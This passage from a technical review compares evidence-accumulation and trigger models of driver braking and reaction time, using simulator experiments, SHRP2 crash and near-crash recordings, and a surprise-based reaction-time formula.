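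They then treated the start of the rise as the end of accumulation. In the 17 participants for whom they could estimate these starting times, the accumulator again matched the distributions better than the noisy trigger, with a summed AIC 81.4 lower. They tentatively suggest that evolutionarily old structures below the cortex accumulate looming until the total reaches the threshold, that a second and much faster process then turns the detection into a key press, and that the electrodes pick up only this second process.

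Markkula and colleagues had not predicted this result and devised the analysis of starting times afterwards, so they treat the explanation as a hypothesis. A late signal of constant length would, on its own, also fit a momentary trigger followed by a quick response. The timing of the signal is evidence against such a trigger, and the timing of the key presses supports the same conclusion. The recordings do not directly show looming being accumulated.

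### Braking behind a car in a simulator

Someone who notices that a car is coming closer may still decide not to brake yet. Xue, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Using perceptual cues for brake response to a lead vehicle*, therefore compared trigger and accumulator models on braking itself rather than on noticing. In a driving simulator in Beijing, 46 drivers followed a car that braked nine times over three short drives, at 2, 4 or 6 metres per second squared and from different speeds. The car's brake lights worked, and drivers chose their own following distance. After events with a time gap above 3.5 seconds were excluded, 336 remained.

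Fitting the models to each event separately took too much computing time, so Xue and colleagues instead fitted them to the 133 events in which speed and time gap were close to the average for one of the nine situations. They tried both looming and inverse tau as the signal. The table gives the AIC for each model.

| Model | Looming | Inverse tau |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary trigger | 520.3 | 493.7 |
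| Accumulator | 436.1 | 427.4 |
| Accumulator with brake lights | 427.1 | 424.1 |

The accumulator models did far better than the trigger models with either signal. The trigger model's errors also followed the pattern from the looming task. It predicted braking later than the drivers did in the situations with the weakest looming, and earlier in the one with the strongest.

The comparison favours the accumulator for other reasons too. Neither model includes non-decision time, but the accumulator has a constant term, which in the looming version adds 0.675 to the total every second from the moment the car ahead starts to brake. Even without looming, the total would reach the threshold of 1 after about 1.5 seconds. Such a term suits participants who know that the car ahead will brake again soon and are watching its lights. On an open road, it would make the modelled driver brake every 1.5 seconds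 without cause. The trigger model has no such term, so part of the accumulator's advantage may come from the drivers' anticipation.

The fitted models with brake lights are consistent with this, giving the driver a 77.5 per cent chance of treating the lights as extra evidence, worth 0.5 per second. However, Durrani and Lee found no measurable contribution from brake lights in their 2023 car-following study. Bontje and colleagues compare the two results in their review and recommend experiments in which the lights and the looming do not change together.

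Xue and colleagues also applied the best accumulator to all 336 events and compared it with a regression on the speed and deceleration of the car ahead and the distance to it. The regression fit better, with an AIC of 1304.3 against 1386.3 and a mean squared error of 0.12 against 0.18. It had an advantage because they had fitted it to all the events and the accumulator to only 133. Some of the accumulator's worst errors came at time gaps below 0.8 seconds or around 3 seconds, which were rare or absent in the data used to fit it. But the main reason to prefer a model of the mechanism over a regression is that it should work in situations outside the fitted range, and the accumulator did not do so in this test.

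### When automation fails or hands over control

Drivers normally expect to do the braking themselves, but with adaptive cruise control they expect the car to do it. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) tested how this expectation affects reaction time. In a simulator in Gothenburg, 49 drivers followed a van at 100 kilometres per hour. On the first drive, ordinary cruise control held the speed, and drivers had to brake whenever the van did. On the second, adaptive cruise control kept a time gap of 2.5 seconds and braked for them, except at the third and sixth of six braking events, when it neither braked nor gave a warning.

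Their models accumulate inverse tau. Without noise, and at distances much greater than the width of a car, the total then has a simple form:

total = λ ln(d₀ / d)

Here d₀ is the distance when the van starts to brake, d is the current distance and λ is the accumulation rate. The driver brakes once the distance has shrunk by a fixed proportion, whatever the speeds.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues set λ before the experiment, using five earlier simulator studies in which the braking car surprised drivers. Average reaction times ranged from 1.04 seconds at a time gap of 1.3 seconds to 3.32 seconds at a gap of 5 seconds. A single λ of 2.7 explained 77 per cent of the variance between the five averages. With that value, a driver in the model brakes when the distance to the van has shrunk by 31 per cent, which takes about 3.5 seconds if the van slows at 3.5 metres per second squared.

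The models correctly predicted that drivers would react sooner to harder braking and later when adaptive cruise control had failed, but the predicted reaction times were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long. Fitting λ to the drive with ordinary cruise control raised it to 4.8. At that value, a driver brakes after the distance has shrunk by 19 per cent, about 2.7 seconds into the same manoeuvre.

They tried two explanations for the later reactions after a failure. Under the expectation model, drivers accumulate only the looming that exceeds what a working system would have let through. This model predicted the average reaction times after a failure with the same λ of 4.8 and no new parameter. Under the arousal model, supervising the system makes drivers less alert and lowers λ, to a fitted value of 1.6. The arousal model had the lower AIC (260.4 against 266.4) because it better reproduced the spread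 of reaction times after a failure. But it also predicts that the extra delay shrinks markedly as the van brakes harder, and the experiment found no significant effect of this kind. When asked afterwards what had first alarmed them, 27 of the 49 drivers said that the system had not acted as they expected. This supports the expectation model, though nine drivers had not noticed any failure.

A much simpler rule had predicted nearly the same reaction times for adaptive cruise control before the experiment. Seppelt and Lee proposed in 2015 that drivers react 1.5 seconds after time-to-collision falls to 4 seconds. In the example above, that is about 5 seconds after the van begins to brake, and the arousal model, with the settings chosen beforehand, gives 4.9 seconds. The fitted comparison did not include the simpler rule, so we can learn more from the experiment about what drivers expect from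 automation than about whether they accumulate evidence.

Recent work on takeover, in which the automation asks the driver to resume control, leaves the same gap. *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, by Sheng, Wu and colleagues, reports a simulator experiment in which 64 drivers heard a tone 150 metres before a construction site. This left them about 13.5 seconds at 40 kilometres per hour and about 5.4 seconds at 100. The paper compares eight models of drivers' response times, all of which accumulate evidence. The accumulation rate depends on speed, lighting and the spacing of street lights, but it stays constant during each takeover, so evidence does not accumulate faster as the barrier gets closer.

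Drivers who had read that the system was reliable had a longer non-decision time in the fitted model. Sheng and colleagues assumed beforehand that reliability affects non-decision time, so the fit alone does not show that it affects non-decision time rather than the threshold. Other takeover models do not use accumulation. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a delay between choosing an action and carrying it out.

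### Thresholds that fall as time runs out

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) had 16 people each make 120 left turns across oncoming traffic in a simulator. As soon as the driver stopped at the line, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away, 4, 5 or 6 seconds from reaching the junction. Drivers turned ahead of it in 47 per cent of the turns, and did so more often when it was farther away or would take longer to arrive.

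Drivers who chose to go pressed the accelerator later when the gap was 6 seconds than when it was 4. An ordinary accumulation model predicts the opposite, because a longer gap is stronger evidence for going and stronger evidence leads to a faster reaction. A model with a constant threshold reproduced the drivers' choices as accurately as any other, but it predicted the wrong trend in their reaction times. Letting the evidence change as the oncoming car approached did not correct this.

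What did correct it was a threshold that falls as the opportunity closes. With T as the time left until the oncoming car arrives, the threshold for either choice is

a(T) = a₀ / (1 + exp(−s (T − T₀)))

The threshold is close to a₀ when plenty of time remains, half of a₀ when T equals T₀, and close to zero when the car has almost arrived. The constant s sets how abruptly it falls. The table compares this rule with a constant threshold of 0.5, using illustrative settings (a₀ = 1, s = 1 per second, T₀ = 5 seconds) and no noise.

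| Time until the oncoming car arrives | Evidence for going, per second | Decision time, constant threshold | Decision time, falling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.0 | 0.50 s | 0.23 s |
| 6 s | 1.5 | 0.33 s | 0.43 s |

With the falling threshold, the driver at 4 seconds needs so little evidence that the decision comes sooner despite the weaker signal.

The full model has eight free parameters, which is a lot for a curve with three points per distance. Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore fitted it to eight of the nine combinations of time and distance and predicted the ninth, repeating this for every combination. The predictions stayed close to the data, except for reaction times when the oncoming car was 150 metres and 4 seconds from the junction, and so travelling at 135 kilometres per hour. The simulator recorded no reaction time for drivers who decided to stay, since they remained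 at the line, so the model's stay decisions could be compared only with drivers' choices.

Later studies have not always needed the falling threshold. According to Bontje and colleagues, it improved the fit for pedestrians in a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues. It did not improve the fit in a later left-turn study by Zgonnikov and others, where the oncoming car sped up or slowed down, or in a 2024 study of overtaking by Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov. In two further studies, Liu and colleagues and Theisen and colleagues estimated the threshold separately for each condition and found it was lowest at intermediate times to arrival, a pattern that a steadily falling threshold cannot produce.

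The evidence is even thinner for emergencies. Models of braking behind a car generally keep the threshold constant, and when Li, Huang and colleagues fitted a falling threshold to emergency braking and steering, it hardly changed. Schumann and colleagues also keep the threshold constant, and in their model urgency acts through surprise instead. A signal that grows with urgency can have much the same effect as a falling threshold, so a better fit for one does not show which of them drivers use.

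### The record across 28 publications

The 2026 review by Bontje and colleagues covers 28 publications, only on decisions and control actions in traffic, and leaves out takeover from automation. It therefore includes neither the looming task nor the study of silent failures, which makes it a largely separate check on the case for accumulation.

Seven of the 28 studies compare accumulation with a trigger based on the momentary signal. Five favour accumulation, including Xue and colleagues' braking study and two studies of steering. One, on car following, finds a partial improvement from accumulation. The seventh, on pedestrians, favours the trigger, but it used accumulator parameters from earlier work without refitting them.

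Only three of the five favourable studies fitted both kinds of model to the same data. The other two compared predicted and observed patterns by eye. Two of the five analyse the same data set, and the other three share an author, who also co-wrote the review. Of the 28 publications, 23 have at least one of the reviewers as an author, which the reviewers disclose. This overlap doesn't make the results wrong, but it means the five studies are not fully independent evidence.

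Accumulation models have a mixed record against other kinds of model. In one study, they predicted road users' paths better than models trained on data, but were no better at predicting their decisions. In another, they reproduced the shape of car-following behaviour well but were mostly less accurate from moment to moment. Bontje and colleagues conclude that accumulation explains the timing of reactions fairly consistently, but that its advantage for other aspects of driving has to be checked case by case.

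Of the 21 publications that estimated accumulation parameters, 14 fitted a single set to all participants together. If one driver always reacts after 0.8 seconds and another always after 1.6, a model fitted to both at once treats the difference as noise within a single driver, so its noise and threshold estimates describe neither driver. Theisen and colleagues checked for this problem by estimating individual and group parameters together, and found the same patterns as in their pooled fit. Theirs is the only such check in the review.

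Ten of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on data or conditions that were not used to fit it. The others show that the model can describe the data used to fit it, which is easier for a model with many parameters, and some models in the review have about twenty.

### Surprise and repetition

Fitting a separate distribution to each person takes many trials, and after that many the event is no longer a surprise. Participants in the looming task knew the car would grow in most trials and had nothing else to attend to. Drivers in the Beijing simulator braked behind the same car nine times in about 15 minutes. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues point out that each participant can be truly surprised only once, so no single data set contains enough surprised reactions across a range of situations.

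Their own results suggest that repetition affects reaction time. They think their first predictions were too slow partly because the accumulation rate came from drivers who met the braking car for the first time, while their own participants had already braked behind the van several times. The earlier studies also involved different manoeuvres and harder braking, so surprise may not account for the whole difference of 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. But drivers also reacted faster to the second failure of adaptive cruise control than to the first, because one failure had changed what they expected of the system. With ordinary cruise control, repeating the event made no significant difference.

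Laboratory tasks also leave out most of the consequences a driver faces for reacting. A participant who pressed the space bar too early heard a tone, whereas a driver who brakes hard unnecessarily disrupts the journey and may be hit from behind, and one who swerves may enter another lane. In the re-planning model, these consequences are part of the evidence a driver accumulates. Reaction times in the looming task are good evidence that people add up looming over time, but they cannot show that drivers add up dissatisfaction with a plan, because the participants had no plan to abandon.

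Recorded crashes and near-crashes involve real surprise and real consequences, and Markkula and colleagues found in 2016 that braking in them depends strongly on urgency. However, they usually provide only one reaction per driver, and no experimenter controls when the danger begins. A simulator offers that control, but its participants no longer expect ordinary traffic after the first sudden stop. This matters because a model based on surprise most needs data on how long an unsuspecting driver goes on expecting ordinary traffic.

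## Crashes and near-crashes recorded in everyday driving

The largest collection of real crashes and near-crashes comes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), a study in the United States. More than 3,000 people aged 16 to 80, at six sites from Seattle to Tampa, did their everyday driving for up to a year in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. They covered tens of millions of kilometres, and the data include about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes.

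### What the recordings contain

One camera filmed the road ahead at 30 frames a second, and sensors logged the car's speed and acceleration, usually ten times a second. Annotators later marked where the driver was looking at each moment and the driver's first visible reaction, such as a change of expression or a leg moving towards the brake.

Most events have no usable signal from the brake pedal or steering wheel, and the data do not give the exact positions of other vehicles. Researchers therefore infer the threat from looming, which is the growth in the visual angle of the vehicle ahead. They calculate this angle from the vehicle's width in each video frame and the camera's optics. They infer the start of braking from the acceleration signal.

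Reviewers watched the video and classified events as crashes or near-crashes. A crash is any contact that measurably transfers energy, including minor bumps. A near-crash is an event in which the driver avoided a crash only by a rapid manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits, with braking above about 4.9 metres per second squared as a guideline. Drivers who notice the danger early and brake gently never enter the data, which affects everything researchers infer from it.

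### When drivers began to brake

In 2016, Markkula and colleagues analysed 357 events in which a driver hit or nearly hit the vehicle ahead. Of these, 46 crashes and 211 near-crashes came from SHRP2. The other 100 events, including 23 from four African countries, came from cameras in commercial cars, trucks and buses. The researchers excluded 34 events, mostly because data were missing or the driver's eyes were closed or still off the road at the critical moment, which left 323.

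For each event in which the driver braked, the acceleration signal was fitted with three connected straight lines. Acceleration is constant at first, then falls steadily, then stays constant at a lower level. The start of the fall shows when the driver began braking, its slope shows how quickly braking built up, and the final level shows how hard the driver braked. The lines fitted well in 282 of 301 events.

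Of the 323 drivers in these recordings, 309 braked, four only steered, and the other ten did neither and crashed. Statistics from police reports had suggested that many drivers who crash make no attempt to avoid it.

An inverse tau of 0.2 per second (a time-to-collision of about 5 seconds) separated two patterns of braking. Times in the table are measured from when the driver first saw a value that high.

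| Driver's gaze | Events | Braked before that moment | Braked within 1 s after it | Braked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked back at the road when inverse tau was already 0.2 or more | 142 | 0 | 141 | 1 |
| Had eyes on the road as inverse tau rose to 0.2 | 122 | 20 | 80 | 22 |

Drivers who looked back at the road late braked an average of 0.42 seconds after looking back, and sooner when the situation was more urgent. Brake timing varied much more among drivers who watched the danger develop.

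The brake lights of the vehicle ahead explained little of this timing. In 59 per cent of the 264 events, they were on the whole time the driver was looking, and in another 7 per cent they never came on. In the remaining third, drivers usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, sometimes five or six seconds after.

In the two-car example, inverse tau reaches 0.2 about 1.1 seconds after the brake lights come on if the time gap is 1.5 seconds, and after 2.0 seconds if the gap is 3 seconds. A driver who brakes half a second after that point is equally quick in both cases, but has reaction times of 1.6 and 2.5 seconds when counted from the brake lights. This is why Markkula and colleagues doubted that reaction time is a meaningful measure in surprise emergencies.

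It is also unclear which moment should mark the end of the reaction time. Drivers increased their braking faster when inverse tau was higher at the start of braking, so a driver in a less urgent conflict might take two seconds or more to reach full braking. Maximum deceleration rose slightly with urgency in near-crashes but did not depend on urgency in crashes, presumably because drivers reached the limit of the vehicle or of what they were willing to do.

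In place of a reaction time, Markkula and colleagues described the start of braking as a share of the time that was left:

share = (start of braking − t₀) / (time of contact without braking − t₀)

Here t₀ is the moment when the driver first sees an inverse tau of 0.2, and the share is the fraction of the time left before contact at t₀ that passes before the driver brakes. A driver with a share of one quarter brakes 0.6 seconds after t₀ if contact is then 2.4 seconds away, and 0.3 seconds after t₀ if it is 1.2 seconds away. The share is negative for drivers who brake before t₀. The average delay and its spread both grew roughly in proportion to the time left at t₀, so the distribution of shares was much the same in urgent and less urgent conflicts.

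Near-crashes by definition involve hard braking, so early reactions may be missing only because those drivers avoided a near-crash. Markkula and colleagues accept that this probably affects their results to some extent. But it does not explain why so few drivers reacted much later than t₀, since late reactions would have led to near-crashes or crashes and stayed in the data. Markkula and colleagues also used the distribution of shares to predict average reaction times in four simulator studies, which are free of this selection effect, and the predictions explained 73 per cent of the variance in those averages.

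### A trigger or an accumulator

Drivers' reactions cluster just after inverse tau reaches 0.2, as if reaching that value triggered them. The matching looming value is about 0.02 radians per second, roughly seven times the 0.003 at which people in controlled tests notice that a vehicle is getting closer. A trigger model does not explain why the threshold is at this level, or why drivers who looked back at the road late reacted faster when the conflict was more urgent.

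Markkula and colleagues argue that accumulation accounts for both, since weak looming early in the approach adds little to the total and strong looming close to the collision quickly pushes it over the threshold. They also noticed that misleading cues were often present in videos of drivers who were watching the road but still braked very late. In one video, a slower vehicle signalled that it would leave the motorway and then stopped in the lane. Later models replaced looming with surprise to handle this kind of conflict between cues, though Markkula and colleagues offer the observation only as an anecdote.

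The study did not fit an accumulator to the events, so Bontje and colleagues count it as indirect support for evidence accumulation. Accumulation predicts the pattern, but nobody compared it with a rival model on these data.

### Braking after a glance away

In *Computational modeling of driver pre-crash brake response, with and without off-road glances*, Svärd, Markkula and colleagues (2021) fitted an accumulator model to real crashes and near-crashes. From the same 257 SHRP2 events, they selected 13 crashes and 39 near-crashes in which the driver's main response was to brake and the signals were good enough.

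The 2017 model, which was later extended, accumulates the difference between observed and predicted looming. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver presses the brake in proportion to that difference and predicts how the looming will shrink. If it doesn't shrink as predicted, evidence builds up again and the driver presses harder. The modeled driver therefore brakes in steps, without planning them.

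To fit the model, Svärd and colleagues removed the driver's braking from each recording and let the car continue at constant speed, which gave the looming the driver would have seen without braking. They simulated each event 1,000 times for every set of parameters, with different random noise each time, and looked for the parameters that made the observed start and build-up of braking most probable.

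To test how looking away from the road affects evidence accumulation, the study compared a version of the model that gathers no evidence during the glance with one that gathers it at a reduced weight, w. It also tested whether the accumulation rate differs between events with and without such a glance. The table gives the AIC of each version, corrected for the small number of events.

| Version of the model | 13 crashes | All 52 events |
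|---|---|---|
| No evidence during glances away | 123.8 | 569.5 |
| Reduced evidence during glances away | 109.1 | 509.4 |
| Separate accumulation rates | 109.9 | 568.0 |
| Reduced evidence and separate rates | 104.8 | 514.7 |

Over all 52 events, the version with reduced evidence did far better than the version with none, and w was about 0.3. A driver who looks away for 1.5 seconds while the looming stays constant would therefore gather about as much evidence as in half a second of looking ahead. Evidence gathered while looking away would help to explain how drivers could brake 0.42 seconds after looking back.

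For the crashes alone, the version with both changes had the lowest AIC. Its accumulation rate was 3.0 in crashes where the driver never looked away and 18.6 in the others. Svärd and colleagues suggest that drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road were less responsive to looming, perhaps because they were drowsy or expected something else to happen. These estimates come from fitting five free parameters to 13 crashes, and the difference nearly disappeared when the near-crashes were included. Selection could also explain the difference, because responsive drivers seldom crash while watching the road but may crash if they look away at the wrong moment.

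In the re-planning model of Schumann and colleagues, the accumulated evidence returns to zero after a reaction. When Svärd and colleagues estimated this reset value from the crashes, it was close to the threshold in several versions of their model, so that more braking could follow at once, but near zero or in between in others. They then fixed it at the threshold. They also fixed the leak, at a value taken from recordings of primate brains, so the study cannot show whether drivers' evidence fades.

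All the versions compared in the study were accumulators, so the results show that an accumulator can describe braking in real crashes, but not that it does so better than a momentary trigger. In 59 per cent of cases the fit was reasonably good, meaning that about half of the simulated drivers began to brake within 0.6 seconds of the real driver.

### From surprise to a formula for reaction time

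In their 2022 study of surprise, Engström and colleagues used a simpler method in which people, rather than an equation, judged when the evidence began and how fast it grew. They aimed to create a reference for an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict, known as NIEON, against which Waymo, which develops automated vehicles, could judge its own system.

An annotator marks two moments in each recording. The first, T₁, is the time of the first surprising observation. For a driver following another vehicle, this is the first surprising brake light or slowing, whichever comes sooner. Brake lights count as surprising on a motorway with no traffic in sight, but not when a queue is visible ahead.

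The second moment, T₂, represents the point when the driver can be certain that the vehicle ahead is coming closer. In rear-end conflicts, it is the first time at or after T₁ that looming reaches 0.05 radians per second. The ramp-up time is the time from T₁ to T₂, which is zero if looming has already reached that level at T₁.

Reaction time runs from T₁ until the car starts to slow in response to the conflict, so it includes foot movement and any delay in the brakes. In five events in the final sample, the driver reacted before looming had reached 0.05, and braking then slowed the growth of looming. Engström and colleagues extended the looming curve for these events as if the driver had not reacted.

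SHRP2 contains 3,788 crashes and near-crashes in which the driver's car struck or nearly struck the vehicle in front. Engström and colleagues drew events at random and kept those in which the driver had to brake harder than usual, the first sign of the conflict was visible on video, the video was good enough to measure looming, and the vehicle ahead stayed mostly in the lane. They stopped after selecting four crashes and 100 near-crashes, and examined only 60 of these in detail because the work was slow.

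| Step | Events |
|---|---|
| Examined in detail | 60 |
| Driver never reacted | −5 |
| Driver looked away from the road ahead | −14 |
| Driver was drowsy or asleep | −1 |
| No looming measurement | −3 |
| Included by mistake | −1 |
| Analysed | 36 |

In 25 of the 36 events, the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly. In seven, the driver closed in on a vehicle that was already stopped or slowing, and in four, the vehicle ahead began to leave the lane and then braked.

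Reaction time rose with ramp-up time, with a correlation of 0.55. The fitted line, in seconds, is

reaction time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A correlation of 0.55 means ramp-up time accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance in reaction time. The rest reflects differences between drivers, annotation errors and other aspects of the situation not captured by ramp-up time. Reaction times also varied more when the ramp-up time was long, as noisy accumulator models predict when evidence grows slowly.

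### Two conflicts worked through

If the two cars from the earlier example are 30 metres apart and nothing suggests that the front car will brake, T₁ is the moment when its brake lights come on. For a car 1.8 metres wide, looming then takes 2.07 seconds to reach 0.05 radians per second. With this ramp-up time, the formula gives a reaction time of 0.63 + 0.47 × 2.07 = 1.60 seconds. If the cars are only 15 metres apart, the ramp-up time is 0.92 seconds and the reaction time is 1.06 seconds.

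Green's value for unexpected brake lights is 1.25 seconds in both cases. At the longer distance, this is 0.35 seconds shorter than the formula's value, and the car travels 7 metres in that time. An investigator who relied on Green's value would call a driver slow for braking after 1.6 seconds, which is the formula's value for an attentive driver. At the shorter distance, Green's value is 0.19 seconds longer than the formula's, so the investigator would excuse a driver who reacted later than the formula predicts. The two methods give the same value when the ramp-up time is 1.3 seconds. If looming is already strong at the first sign of conflict, the formula gives 0.63 seconds, about half of Green's value.

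In the first example, the driver brakes almost half a second before T₂. The formula gives this result whenever the ramp-up time exceeds about 1.2 seconds, so T₂ can't be the moment when the driver decides to brake. It works as a measure of how fast the situation is developing.

The regression line from the braking experiments predicts a reaction time of only 0.95 seconds at the same 1.5-second time gap. The comparison is rough because the cars in those experiments braked at different rates, but it suggests how much faster people react when they expect the car ahead to brake, as most of those participants did.

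### The test on four simulator studies

Engström and colleagues then applied the formula, without refitting it, to the four driving simulator studies that Markkula and colleagues had used in 2016. They included only each participant's first encounter with the braking car, since later ones were no longer a surprise. Times in the table are in seconds.

| Study | Drivers | Time gap | Ramp-up time | Observed reaction time | Predicted reaction time |
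|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson and colleagues, 2018 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Markkula, 2014 (trucks) | 48 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.82 | 2.02 |
| Engström and colleagues, 2010 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.18 | 1.87 |
| Aust and colleagues, 2013 | 8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.16 | 2.36 |

The formula explained 62 per cent of the variance between the four averages (R² = 0.62). A constant prediction of 1.25 seconds is close to the first study's average but misses the last study's by 1.9 seconds. Across all four, it is less accurate than predicting their overall mean every time.

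Three of the four ramp-up times lie outside the range of the data behind the formula, where the longest was 2.2 seconds. The predictions remain reasonable there, which is encouraging, but drivers in the study by Aust and colleagues took 0.8 seconds longer to react than predicted. This error accounts for most of the total squared error. That study had only eight drivers, so its average is uncertain, but the formula's line may also be too flat for conflicts that develop slowly. The formula also puts the two middle studies in the wrong order, because the truck drivers reacted sooner despite a longer ramp-up time.

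The looming-based prediction of 2016 did slightly better on the same four averages, with 73 per cent. In these scenarios, the car ahead brakes without warning, which makes looming grow, so nearly all of the looming is surprising. The two approaches would differ when drivers close in on purpose, for example behind a vehicle leaving the road, but the SHRP2 sample contains only four such events.

### Weaknesses of the design

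An annotator has to judge which brake lights would have surprised the driver. Two people annotated each event separately and discussed any difference of 0.3 seconds or more, which catches individual mistakes but not assumptions that both share. Ramp-up time and reaction time both start at T₁, so if an annotator places T₁ half a second too early, both come out half a second too long. Such errors alone would produce a positive correlation between the two. The simulator test avoids this problem because the experimenters knew exactly when the brake lights came on.

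The choice of 0.05 radians per second for T₂ also favours the formula. Engström and colleagues call the exact value somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it to get a good fit without losing too many events in which looming never rose that high. The same rule would therefore probably achieve a correlation a little below 0.55 on new events.

Engström and colleagues excluded five of the 60 events, one crash and four near-crashes, because the driver never reacted and so had no reaction time to include in the regression. The formula therefore describes only drivers who reacted, although reacting too late to brake is also part of the range of human behaviour. Even drivers who reacted may have been looking through the windscreen without paying attention to the vehicle ahead, and mind-wandering can't be seen on video.

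Selection can also affect the slope. When a conflict develops slowly, a driver who reacts early can brake gently and stay out of the data, so only late reactions are recorded. In a fast conflict, even a quick driver has to brake hard, so the event counts as a near-crash. Recorded reaction times would therefore rise more steeply with ramp-up time than drivers' actual reaction times do. Requiring harder braking than usual from the outset reduces this bias, and reaction time still rises with ramp-up time in the simulator studies, which have no such selection.

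The sample is also small and covers only rear-end conflicts, with thirty-six events, of which at most three are crashes. Researchers would have to write new rules for T₁ and T₂ to cover a vehicle that cuts in or fails to yield. Engström and colleagues estimate that about thirty scenario types would cover most real events, but they left tests of other types for later work. Analyzing more events would require reducing the manual work. *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data*, by Liu, Engström and Markkula, addresses part of this problem by detecting when braking starts in large data sets that lack pedal signals.

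### What the recordings cannot show about plans

In all three studies, braking depends on how the conflict unfolds, which rules out a fixed delay. None of them can show that the driver replaced one plan with another, because the recordings contain the car's movement and the driver's gaze but not the driver's intentions.

The way braking builds up does not clearly distinguish the re-planning model from the model of Svärd and colleagues. In a number of the events that Markkula and colleagues analysed, deceleration rose in steps. The re-planning model could produce such steps when a first plan proves too weak and leads to a second full re-plan. The model of Svärd and colleagues also produces them, by correcting the brake pedal each time looming exceeds the prediction. Harder braking in more urgent conflicts is also ambiguous, since a planner would choose to brake harder and a driver who corrects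 repeatedly would end up doing so.

Engström and colleagues' formula assumes that a driver changes belief once and then makes one evasive manoeuvre. If a driver was already slowing gently, the annotator marked the point where the driver began to brake harder, so the reaction time does not include earlier, smaller adjustments.

The re-planning model also separates the time a driver takes to recognise the danger from the time the driver then takes to give up the old plan. A recording cannot separate the two, because the acceleration signal looks the same whether the driver recognised the danger late or recognised it early but kept to the old plan.

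## The re-planning model compared with drivers in three conflicts

A simulation shows the step at which the simulated driver recognises the danger and the step at which they give up the old plan. To see whether the model behaves like human drivers, Schumann and colleagues ran it in three conflicts for which measurements of drivers exist. In the first, a car ahead brakes. In the second, an oncoming car enters the driver's lane. In the third, a car at a junction turns into the driver's path without yielding. The team tuned 13 parameters by hand on the first two conflicts and then ran the model on the third with the same values.

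### A braking car ahead

The human data for this conflict are two regression lines. The first, from the braking experiments, relates average reaction time to the time gap. The second, from the crashes and near-crashes that Markkula and colleagues analysed, relates how hard drivers braked to the inverse of time-to-collision when they began braking.

In the simulations, both cars start at the same speed, between 10 and 25 metres per second, and the car ahead then brakes hard until it stops. Random draws make every run different, so Schumann and colleagues ran each of 28 combinations of speed and time gap 32 times, for 896 runs in all.

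In the run with a reaction time of 1.4 seconds, perception and accumulation take 0.6 seconds each, and changing pedals takes 0.2. The cars start 22.5 metres apart at 15 metres per second. The limit on visible looming explains little of the delay in perception, because at 22.5 metres a closing speed of 0.63 metres per second is enough to exceed it, and a car braking at 5 metres per second squared produces that speed within one 0.2-second step. Most of the delay probably comes from the way the model combines each noisy observation with the driver's earlier expectations.

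The collision costs show why accumulation takes as long as it does. Suppose again that the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared. When the driver recognises the danger, contact is 2.4 seconds away at an impact speed of 15 metres per second, which costs 14,000 for each step after contact. Eighteen steps of the plan fall after contact, so the surprise is 18 × 14,000 = 252,000. It grows by 14,000 at every step because one more step of the plan then falls after contact. The accumulated total reaches 0.90 on the third step and 1.23 on the fourth, 0.6 seconds after the first. The driver then re-plans and chooses emergency braking, because at this fairly low speed slowing down costs less than leaving the lane.

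The model reacts more slowly than undistracted drivers at short time gaps. Its reaction times stay close to 1 second for gaps from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and rise with the gap after that. The speed of the two cars and the choice between braking and swerving make little difference. The regression line for undistracted drivers gives 0.95 seconds at a gap of 1.5 seconds, which agrees well with the model, but 0.69 seconds at a gap of 0.9 seconds. This difference hardly affects the measure of fit, because the measure compares the published line with a straight line through the simulated reaction times over gaps from 0.9 to 3.6 seconds.

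Schumann and colleagues suggest that the model's reaction times have a floor of about 1 second because accumulation takes a minimum time, however strong the evidence. At 15 metres per second and the shortest gap, 0.5 seconds, a driver has 1.7 seconds until contact if the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so one who reacts after a second has 0.7 seconds left. The model crashed only at this gap. The experiments behind the line do not cover gaps this short, so the floor has not been tested on people.

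The line is also a questionable target for a model of surprise, because it comes mostly from drivers who expected the braking. The formula that Engström and colleagues fitted to drivers in real conflicts gives about 1.4 seconds for the example above if the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared. By matching the line, the model comes closer to drivers who are ready to brake than to those who are surprised.

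Drivers brake harder in more urgent conflicts, both in the simulations and in the recordings. The model produces this because a plan that brakes harder than necessary has lower pragmatic value. The strength of the effect depends on two tuned preferences, for keeping speed and for gentle braking, so the match with the recorded decelerations comes mostly from the tuning.

The choice of manoeuvre is closer to a real prediction, since Schumann and colleagues found no study that measured it in enough detail to compare. Whatever the time gap, the model usually brakes at low speeds and usually swerves, with or without braking, at high speeds. At 15 metres per second, it is more likely to swerve when the gap is short and to brake without swerving when the gap is longer. Some evidence from drivers conflicts with this pattern at 15 metres per second. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues,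 2025) cites a 2021 analysis by Sarkar and colleagues of rear-end conflicts in SHRP2, which found that drivers tend to prefer braking to steering when time-to-collision is already short.

When the simulated driver swerves, it often needs more than one plan. In a run at 25 metres per second with a time gap of 1 second, the driver re-plans 0.6 seconds after the car ahead brakes, choosing to slow a little and steer around it. This plan avoids the collision but leaves the driver's car between two lanes for a long time. Evidence against the plan builds up, and the driver re-plans 2.2 seconds later and again 1.8 seconds after that. Even the last plan does not bring the car neatly back to the middle of a lane, because the limited search misses the best path.

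In this run the driver recognised the braking after only 0.2 seconds. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to a smaller initial distance, but a 1-second gap at 25 metres per second is 25 metres, slightly more than the distance in the 1.4-second run. Chance differences between runs may explain this better.

### An oncoming car in the driver's lane

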